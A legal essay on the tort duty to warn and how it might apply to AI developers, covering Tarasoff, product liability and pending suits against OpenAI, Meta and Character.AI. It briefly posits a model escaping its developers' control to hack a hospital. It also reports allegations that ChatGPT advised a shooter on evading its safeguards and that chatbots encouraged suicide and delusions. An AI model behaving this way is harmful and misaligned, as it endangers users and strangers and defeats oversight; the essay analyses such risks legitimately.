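# The Legal Duty to Warn as a Model for AI Developers' Obligations

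## What is a legal duty to warn?

A legal duty to warn is an obligation to tell other people about a danger they may not see. A person or company that fails to give a required warning may have to compensate anyone harmed as a result. Landowners must tell guests about hidden hazards on their property, manufacturers must tell customers how their products could harm them, and a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to act to protect the intended victim. American courts have worked out the manufacturer's duty in great detail, so it is a natural starting point for asking what the makers of powerful AI models owe to the people those models might hurt.

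### Tort law and the Restatements

The duty to warn is part of tort law, the branch of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The injured person (the plaintiff) brings the suit, rather than a prosecutor. The usual remedy is money, and the plaintiff normally has to show only that her account is more likely true than not.

Most tort suits allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to others. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm. *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, a California model jury instruction for product cases, has jurors weigh how likely and severe the harm was, based on what the company knew or should have known, against the burden of preventing it. That comparison often favors a warning, because adding a sentence to a label costs so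 little.

Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. If a soda bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler can owe damages even if its inspections were as good as anyone's. Product liability, the set of rules that holds sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, draws on both negligence and strict liability.

These rules are mostly common law, meaning that judges made them case by case and state by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of them called Restatements. Courts rely heavily on the Restatements, but a Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, and courts sometimes refuse. Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to adopt the Restatement on product liability, though it acknowledged that some of the Restatement's principles had informed its thinking.

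### Two statements of the duty

The older of the two main formulations is section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965. It covers anyone who supplies a "chattel", a movable physical thing, for someone else to use. In the text that the Illinois Courts quote, the supplier is liable for physical harm if three conditions hold together:

- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the thing is probably dangerous for the use it is meant for;
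- the supplier has no reason to think that the users will realize this;
- the supplier does not take reasonable care to tell them about the danger, or about the facts that create it.

This is a negligence rule, since liability depends on what the supplier knew and how carefully it acted. It also covers suppliers who are not in business, such as someone who lends a neighbor a ladder without mentioning a rung they know is cracked.

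Two details of the wording matter for AI. The rule protects people whom the supplier should expect "to be endangered by its probable use", which can include people other than the user. But the harm has to come from using the thing in the manner for which the supplier provided it. *Mele v. Turner* gives the section's heading as "Chattel Known To Be Dangerous for Intended Use". This requirement fits awkwardly with cases where a criminal uses the thing for a purpose its maker never wanted.

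The newer formulation, section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), focuses on the product and applies to commercial sellers and distributors. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that a product can be defective because the particular item was made incorrectly, because its design is bad, or because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. Under 2(c), the third kind of defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". For example, a drain cleaner that works as intended is still defective if its label lacks a warning that mixing it with bleach releases a toxic gas.

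The word "defect" makes this look like strict liability, but with "foreseeable" and "reasonable" doing so much of the work it sits close to negligence. Nor are the categories as clean as they look. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who led the drafting of the 1998 Restatement, later came to doubt the sharpness of their own divisions. (Whether an AI model counts as a "product" or a "chattel" in the first place is a separate dispute.)

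California lets a plaintiff sue for failure to warn in both negligence and strict liability at once. The Judicial Council of California's jury instructions list the elements of each claim in *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) and *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025). Under both, the danger must have been known or knowable, ordinary users must have been unlikely to recognize it, the warning must have been missing or inadequate, and the lack of an adequate warning must have been a substantial factor in the harm. Both instructions also cover foreseeable misuse, which section 388's text does not. Only the negligence claim requires proof that a reasonable company would have given the warning, so a seller that had sensible reasons for not warning can defeat that claim and still lose on strict liability.

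### Avoiding a danger and deciding whether to accept it

The Judicial Council of California quotes a 2013 decision, *Buckner v. Milwaukee Electric Tool Corp.*, that distinguishes two purposes of a warning. If careful use can avoid or lessen the danger, the maker may have to explain how to use the product carefully, for example by wearing goggles or keeping the guard on a saw. If the danger is unavoidable, as with the side effects of many drugs, the maker has to give people enough information to decide whether to use the product.

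The first purpose of a warning is safety, and it succeeds if there are fewer injuries. The second is closer to consent. A patient who learns that a drug damages the liver in one case out of ten thousand may have no way to take it more carefully, and can only decide whether to take it. If she takes it and falls ill, the warning has still served its purpose of letting her decide with knowledge of the risk.

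The difference affects who has to receive the warning, and when. A warning meant to prevent an injury can go to anyone able to act on it, such as a nurse watching for symptoms. If the purpose is to give someone a choice, the warning has to reach her, or a person choosing on her behalf, before she runs the risk, and it must be possible to refuse. People who live downwind of a chemical plant can use a warning of a leak to shut their windows, but a notice that the plant exists and might leak is much less useful to them because nobody was offering them a choice.

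### A worked example: K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for failing to warn about their software. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. The jurors were instructed to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw, because a federal statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, Associated Press).

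The jurors filled in one form for each company, the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and its *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Both forms contain the same seven questions, and the jury answered yes to every one. Questions 1 and 2 concern whether the company was careless in design or operation and whether that carelessness harmed K.G.M. Questions 3 to 7 cover the failure-to-warn claim and closely follow the state's negligence instruction.

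Question 3 was whether the company knew, or reasonably should have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), an NPR story, describes some of the evidence. According to one internal Meta memo, 11-year-olds returned to Instagram at four times the rate of rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. Huamani and Ortutay reported the answer as a finding that the companies knew of the danger, but a juror who thought only that the companies should have known would also have answered yes.

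Question 4 was whether the company knew or should have known that users would not realize the danger. This question was included because the law does not require warnings about obvious dangers. K.G.M. began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine (11, according to NPR), and it's hard to imagine a child that age recognizing that they were developing a compulsion.

California law generally leaves question 5, whether the company failed to warn adequately, to the jury. At trial, both companies pointed to their safety features and user controls. Those may well reduce a danger, but a control in a settings menu is not a warning about the danger it guards against.

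Question 6 was whether a reasonable platform designer or operator, in similar circumstances, would have given a warning or instructions for safe use. This question applied the standard of care, and it would not be needed under strict liability.

Question 7 was whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Meta blamed the plaintiff's turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. She did not have to show that the failure to warn was the only or main cause. Still, question 7 differs from question 2, because someone could believe that Instagram's design hurt this girl but doubt that a warning would have kept a nine-year-old off it. Proving what a warning would have changed is often the hardest part of a failure-to-warn case.

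The first element of the standard instruction is that the defendant made, distributed or sold a "product", but the questions on both forms refer to a "platform" and never use the word "product". NPR described the verdict as the first finding by a jury that social media apps should count as defective products, which goes further than the jury's written answers.

The jury set K.G.M.'s compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On a *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, it also found, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding allowed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The totals were $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube, according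 to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026). It is impossible to tell how much of this was for the missing warning, because the jury entered a single figure for compensation and could reach that step by answering yes to either question 2 or question 7.

The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages and their apportionment, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve votes, so the award passed with the minimum number of votes.

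Meta then asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict. It argued that other people's content, not the platform, had addicted the plaintiff, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Google also filed motions. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that Kuhl rejected both companies' motions on June 9. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The appeals appear to be still pending as of early December 2026.

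A second Los Angeles jury has not tested the theory either. The next trial had reached jury selection when Meta settled on October 30 (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2 (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). A jury verdict binds only the parties to it. K.G.M.'s case was a "bellwether", a test case for about 2,000 related lawsuits, and the verdict probably affects their settlement value, but it is much weaker evidence of what appellate judges will accept.

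### Frontier developers and three scenarios

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The same act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This work includes developing and storing a model as well as deploying it. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful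 human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information that people could already get in much the same form from other public sources does not count.

These thresholds decide when the act's transparency and reporting duties apply. Tort law has no such minimum, and K.G.M. was one person. She was also the user of the product, the person it endangered and the person who lacked the information, all at once. Three hypothetical scenarios pull those roles apart:

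- Scenario A: a malicious user gets a publicly available model's help in making a biological weapon, and releases it. The user understands the danger perfectly well. The victims may never have touched the model.
- Scenario B: someone uses a model to attack critical infrastructure, such as a regional power grid, and people die when hospitals and water pumps fail. California's definition covers the cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs step by step could fall outside it however many people die.
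- Scenario C: a model that the company uses only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research, acts outside its developers' control and harms outsiders, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers. The company has sold nothing, and it has no customer who could have read a label.

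## Why would an AI company owe a warning to strangers?

The people hurt in the three scenarios are strangers to the developer. They bought nothing from it, and in Scenarios A and B another person chose to harm them. By default, the common law does not require anyone to warn a stranger about a danger they did not create. The Restatement (Second) of Torts gives the example of a man who sees a blind stranger about to step in front of a car. He could stop the stranger with a word but says nothing, and he owes no damages.

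Defenders of the rule argue that a general duty to help could make anyone liable for almost anything, and that a court would have no good way to choose which of a hundred silent onlookers should pay damages. Not every legal system follows the rule. Under section 138 of Germany's criminal code, a person who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits a crime by telling neither the authorities nor the intended victim, even if they have no connection to the would-be killer. American law has no general counterpart, so a plaintiff there has to find an exception to the rule.

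### Creating a risk and being responsible for a person

The two main exceptions appear in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, which is separate from the product liability Restatement. One exception is for people who create the danger. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care, although courts can exempt whole classes of cases for policy reasons. Section 39 extends this duty to risks that continue after the conduct ends, even if the conduct was blameless. For example, a driver whose truck breaks down on a dark bend through no fault of her own still has to put out flares.

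The other exception is for special relationships. Section 40 covers relationships with the person in danger, such as a hotel's with its guests. Section 41 covers relationships with the person who poses the danger. It lists those of parents with dependent children, custodians with people in their custody, employers with employees whose jobs help them do harm, and mental-health professionals with patients.

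Courts do add to the list. In 2018 California's supreme court recognized a special relationship between universities and their students, in a suit by a student whose classmate had stabbed her in a chemistry laboratory. But in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), which concerned a coach's sexual abuse of young athletes, the same court held that policy reasons can narrow a duty to protect but cannot create one where the defendant neither caused the danger nor had a special relationship. A plaintiff under California law therefore has to show more than that a warning would have been easy and sensible.

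### Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California

The best-known case on special relationships began at Berkeley, where a student named Prosenjit Poddar met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes and fell in love with her. She did not feel the same way, and Poddar became severely depressed and sought treatment at the university hospital.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, Tobriner (1976) had to take the parents' allegations as true because the trial court had dismissed the suit before hearing any evidence. They alleged that Poddar told a psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill Tatiana. At Moore's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they let him go when he appeared rational. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then directed that nobody take further action to detain him. According to Tobriner, nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar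 killed her on October 27, 1969, about two months after confiding in Moore.

Tobriner, writing for four of the seven justices, held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, this might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The duty is therefore to protect, and a warning is one way to do that. Moore had called the police, but the court still let the parents pursue their claim against the therapists.

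The court held, however, that the campus police had no duty to warn Tatiana. They knew about the threat and had detained Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or with her, and without one, knowing about a danger and being able to act on it did not create a duty.

Justice Mosk agreed that the therapists could be liable, but only because they had predicted violence. He would have dropped the words "should have determined" because he doubted that psychiatrists could forecast violence reliably enough to be held to a professional standard.

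### Identifiable victims and confidentiality

Poddar did not name his intended victim to Moore, but the opinion describes her as readily identifiable as Tatiana, and this became important in later law. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighborhood if released, without saying which child. The county sent him home without warning anyone, and he killed a local boy within a day. California's supreme court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable target. A federal court in Nebraska disagreed that same year in *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, after a psychiatric patient fired a shotgun into a nightclub. The court considered it enough that the therapist could foresee danger to a class of people.

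California's legislature wrote the duty into a statute in 1985 and limited it to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Therapists there can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior reports in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 more permit them to, and four recognize no such duty.

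The main objection to *Tarasoff* was always confidentiality. If patients expect their therapists to report them, the most dangerous ones may keep quiet or stay away, and go untreated. *Tarasoff: Protective Privilege Versus Public Peril*, an article in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, summarizes a brief in which the Northern California Psychiatric Society sided with the university. Justice Clark made a similar argument in dissent. Tobriner answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". That ranks the two interests but doesn't show whether the duty saves lives. Some evidence suggests it does not. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This is one study of state-level data, and states that adopt these laws may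 differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

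OpenAI acknowledges that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, that she opened another, and that it did not alert the police to the banned account. According to Lior, the company explained that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted law enforcement, though this apology was not an admission that the law had required it to.

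The plaintiffs allege more, though no court has tested their claims. One complaint, filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries, alleges that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". It also alleges that a safety team reviewed the conversations and urged management to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders only deactivated the account (Michigan Public, 2026). Lawsuits filed in September also allege that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, overrode the safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

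Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a consultant's briefing on the court records, counts 38 cases: seven by families in April, thirty more on September 2, and one by the province and the local school board on September 21. The province wants to recover public spending, including the cost of policing, health care and a new school. Its complaint copies the headings of its eight claims from one of the family suits. They rest on quite different grounds:

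- The claim that OpenAI should have warned law enforcement relies on *Tarasoff*, and so on a special relationship with the shooter.
- The claims of negligent entrustment (handing a dangerous tool to someone known to be unfit to have it), aiding and abetting, and careless design concern what OpenAI supplied. A further claim is that it failed to warn users and the public of known risks.
- The claim of negligent undertaking is that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. This is a recognized exception of its own, but it usually requires that someone relied on the promise or that the careless effort made things worse.

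In its motions to dismiss the family suits, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replies that the decision not to report was made in the United States (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). As reported, OpenAI does not argue in the motions that it owed no duty.

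Whether an AI company has a duty to warn could depend heavily on which court hears the case. *Tarasoff* is not binding in Canada. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's supreme court held that a psychiatrist may reveal a patient's plans if there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, but it did not decide whether the psychiatrist is required to.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions to dismiss as of early December 2026. In the latest reported ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. CP24 reports that she also found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

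### The Florida State University lawsuit

A woman suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged an earlier shooting, which killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues in a motion that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. That motion, too, appears to be undecided.

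The two cases differ in what the company knew and when. OpenAI says it identified an account associated with the Florida gunman shortly after the attack and then shared information with the police. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) also reports that there is a criminal investigation in Florida and that the company denies wrongdoing. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the alleged warning signs reached human reviewers about eight months before anyone died. Mosk's version of *Tarasoff* would impose liability only for dangers the defendant had actually recognized. If it applied to AI companies, the Florida claim would probably fail on OpenAI's account of the facts, and the Tumbler Ridge claim might survive.

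### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior favors a duty close to Mosk's. It would arise only when an automated system has flagged a user and human reviewers have looked at the case. Lior also thinks confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it was in *Tarasoff*, since AI companies have weaker obligations of secrecy than therapists do. Their legal obligations are weaker, but that does less to answer the worry about deterrence, which depends on what users expect. A person who confides violent thoughts to a chatbot because it feels private may stop if the company starts calling the police, regardless of its legal obligations.

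The problem gets worse with more users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning a killing, and that its review process catches 45 of them while wrongly reporting only one innocent user in 100,000. The police would receive about 5,000 mistaken reports along with the 45 correct ones, so more than 99% of the people reported would be harmless. Human review can improve the ratio, but the reviewers are not clinicians, and even clinicians are bad at predicting violence. A company might also decide to monitor its users less closely, since a threat it never learns about cannot trigger the duty. Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness.

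The legal difficulty is establishing a relationship between the company and the user that creates a duty to warn. Lior summarizes the logic of *Tarasoff* as a duty for those who have special knowledge of a serious threat and are in a position to address it, but the campus police fit that description and the court did not hold them liable. A plaintiff has to show something more, perhaps that a company takes on a responsibility comparable to a therapist's when it holds long, intimate conversations with a user, monitors them and can end them. A judge could accept this for a chatbot that acts as a confidant, though it is harder to accept for one that someone uses to fix spreadsheets. The company also has little power over either user, since it can close an account but the user may open another, as Van Rootselaar did.

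### A duty about a user and a duty about a model

If the company's relationship with the user creates the duty, then the duty concerns that user. It arises when the company learns, or perhaps should have learned, that the user is dangerous. The company then has to report the user's name and the threat, most naturally to the police or the intended victim. This duty would not require the company to tell anyone what its model is capable of.

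If the company's duty comes from having created a hazard, it concerns the model. The duty can arise before any user misuses the model or looks suspicious, as soon as the developer has reason to think that, for example, the model gives amateurs useful help with pathogens. The warning would describe the capability and the limits of the safeguards. The company would owe care to anyone the model foreseeably endangers, which raises the problem of how to warn very large groups of unnamed people.

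In Scenario A, the relationship helps only if the malicious user has an account that the developer can see. If he has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can copy and run privately, the developer has nothing to flag. In Scenario C there is no dangerous customer, because the company's own model escaped control. *Tarasoff* is close to useless there, but section 7 applies quite naturally because the company built and ran the system that broke into the hospital.

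The Tumbler Ridge suits contain both theories. The *Tarasoff* claim depends mainly on what the reviewers concluded in June 2025, while the claims about the product depend mainly on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. CP24 summarizes reporting by *Mother Jones*, based partly on unnamed sources, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. If that is accurate, OpenAI looks less like the man who watched the blind stranger step into the road and more like someone who helped create the danger.

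Hazard creation is too broad a basis for a duty to warn. Steelmakers and publishers of chemistry textbooks also make some crimes easier, but nobody expects them to warn potential victims. Section 7 lets courts exclude such cases, and even if they don't, a criminal's free choice may break the chain of causation. The case for a duty is stronger if a developer's own tests have revealed a specific and serious danger that outsiders cannot see.

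### Would it matter if a rival had built the same thing?

The moral idea behind section 7 is that people who put others in danger owe them more than a bystander does. A developer can reply that if it had held back, a competitor would have released something just as capable, and the public would be in the same danger. This reply has some legal support, because the commentary to section 7 compares the risk people face with the risk they would have faced without the defendant's conduct.

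A developer should not be excused from its duty to the public just because other models pose the same risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a deadly engineered outbreak is 1% with no capable model publicly available, 3% with one, and still 3% with three equally capable ones. Removing any one of the three would leave the chance at 3%, so each developer could truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, although together the three have tripled it. If that claim excused one developer, it would excuse all three, and nobody would owe the public anything.

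Derek Parfit discussed this kind of mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Tort law similarly treats two fires as causes of the damage when they merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone.

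A developer has an even weaker excuse for silence if a rival would have built the model but hasn't. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job in chemical and biological weapons research. If George refuses, a more zealous candidate will take it. Philosophers still argue about whether George should accept, but if he does, the other man's willingness to take the job doesn't excuse leaving the flasks unlabeled. Similarly, the existence of rivals bears on whether a developer may build a model, but has little bearing on whether it should disclose what it knows after building one, since the rival would have owed the same warning. And if a company says it must compete because others would be less careful, its argument depends on being more careful itself, which obviously includes being candid about known dangers.

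A developer that only adds to an existing hazard has a better argument, but it supports owing less care, not owing none. If its model raises the yearly chance of an outbreak from 3% to 3.1%, and such an outbreak would kill 10,000 people, the increase is ten expected deaths a year. That is ample reason to give a warning that takes little effort and does some good. The duty ends when the developer has nothing new to warn about, for example because its model is weaker than several public ones whose dangers are already well known. It would return if the developer's own tests found something new.

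## Does product liability law cover AI models?

Negligence law applies to any conduct that puts others at unreasonable risk, so a court can find a developer negligent without deciding whether an AI model is a product. Strict liability for a missing warning applies only to products. Whether a model is a product therefore matters most when a plaintiff cannot show that a reasonable company would have given the warning.

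If an AI developer gave no warning because its early test results were ambiguous and it didn't want to cause a false alarm, a jury might accept that as reasonable and reject a negligence claim. The victim's case would then depend on whether the model was a product.

### Software, services and ideas

The 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property. A language model is intangible, so a plaintiff has to argue that it is similar enough.

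In the commentary *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Ayanian, a law student, writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The cited case is a 1984 California tax dispute about programs on punch cards, which is a weak guide to liability for a death. Trial courts have since split over whether social media platforms are products. SCOCAblog's commentary *The platform is the product* argues that California courts should treat platform features as products.

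Product liability law is harder to apply to words and ideas than to software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to work as designed. A chatbot is software designed to produce text, so both the holding and the suggestion seem to apply to it.

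### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the leading ruling on product status, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character Technologies' app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true because neither side had yet presented evidence. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms (such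 as stuttering and "Uhm") and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia also complained about what the characters had written to her son, but Conway reasoned that the design defects had made those conversations possible.

Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged monitoring her son's use of technology or routinely reading warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The useful warning here would have gone to a parent, who was neither the user nor the person in danger.

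On negligence, Conway found that the defendants had a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. This is the hazard-creation argument, and she accepted it without relying on *Tarasoff*. She was not persuaded that the company's control over its app gave it the kind of custody over Sewell that creates a duty to prevent suicide.

Google remained in the case partly as an alleged component maker, because Garcia claimed that it had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate it. A frontier developer that licenses its model to other companies could face a similar claim over a chatbot it never sold to the public.

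Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. The National Law Review describes it as a finding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, describes the question as still open. Conway called the app a product only for some claims, and only at the pleading stage. She refused to certify an early appeal, as the National Law Review notes elsewhere, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

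Conway's test may not survive review by a higher court in its present form. In Scenario A, the victims' lawyers would argue that the defect was a weak safeguard, and the developer would reply that the harm came from information in the model's answers. Conway's point that design made the harmful conversations possible would favor the victims. But design makes everything a model writes possible, so a higher court could decide that her test leaves nothing that counts as "ideas".

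### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, his parents make separate failure-to-warn claims in strict liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to stay in the conversation. They also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April.

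OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its answer to his parents' lawsuit cites more than 100 crisis prompts, misuse of the service and risk factors he already had, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. The prompts may matter at trial, but urging Adam to get help addressed the danger he was already in. His parents argue that ChatGPT made that danger worse, and a warning about that would have had to describe the product itself.

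The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also killed himself, are more specific about what was missing. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. A warning about this would be easy to write, but it might not affect a lonely user at four in the morning.

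In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy brought *Raine*, *Shamblin* and ten other suits together before one court in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431). His order paused further challenges to the pleadings until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in these proceedings. If the court agrees, the strict-liability claims could fail while the negligence claims continue. The court does not appear to have ruled on this point as of early December 2026.

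One of the twelve suits has a related case in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her son's paranoid delusions about her (Fortune (2025)). Soelberg's estate filed *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court over his suicide. Both estates bring strict-liability claims for failure to warn, according to Courthouse News.

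On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favor of the state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. He refused the request partly because failure-to-warn liability depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about violence toward others. By the same logic, evidence that a developer knew its model could worsen depression would not show that it knew the model could help someone attack a power grid.

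### Free speech and Section 230

Section 230 covers only content that other people provide, so it fits a chatbot poorly. The company's own model composes the replies, even if it learned how from other people's writing. OpenAI has invoked the statute in *Raine*, but there appears to be no ruling on that defense yet. Meta had a stronger Section 230 argument in K.G.M.'s case, because other people had made the posts and videos, but the trial judge still let the verdict stand.

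In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. This was shrewd, because a company that calls the output its own speech undermines any claim that somebody else provided it. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She doubted that text from a language model reflects the kind of expressive choice a human speaker makes.

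FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because a reader's interest in a text doesn't obviously depend on what wrote it. Even if a higher court sides with FIRE, failure-to-warn claims should be safer than most. They object to the company's silence about its product, and they can succeed without banning a word of the chatbot's output. (Making a company speak raises First Amendment questions too, but courts have long accepted factual warnings on commercial goods.)

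### The state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by claiming that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general's complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices and on common law.

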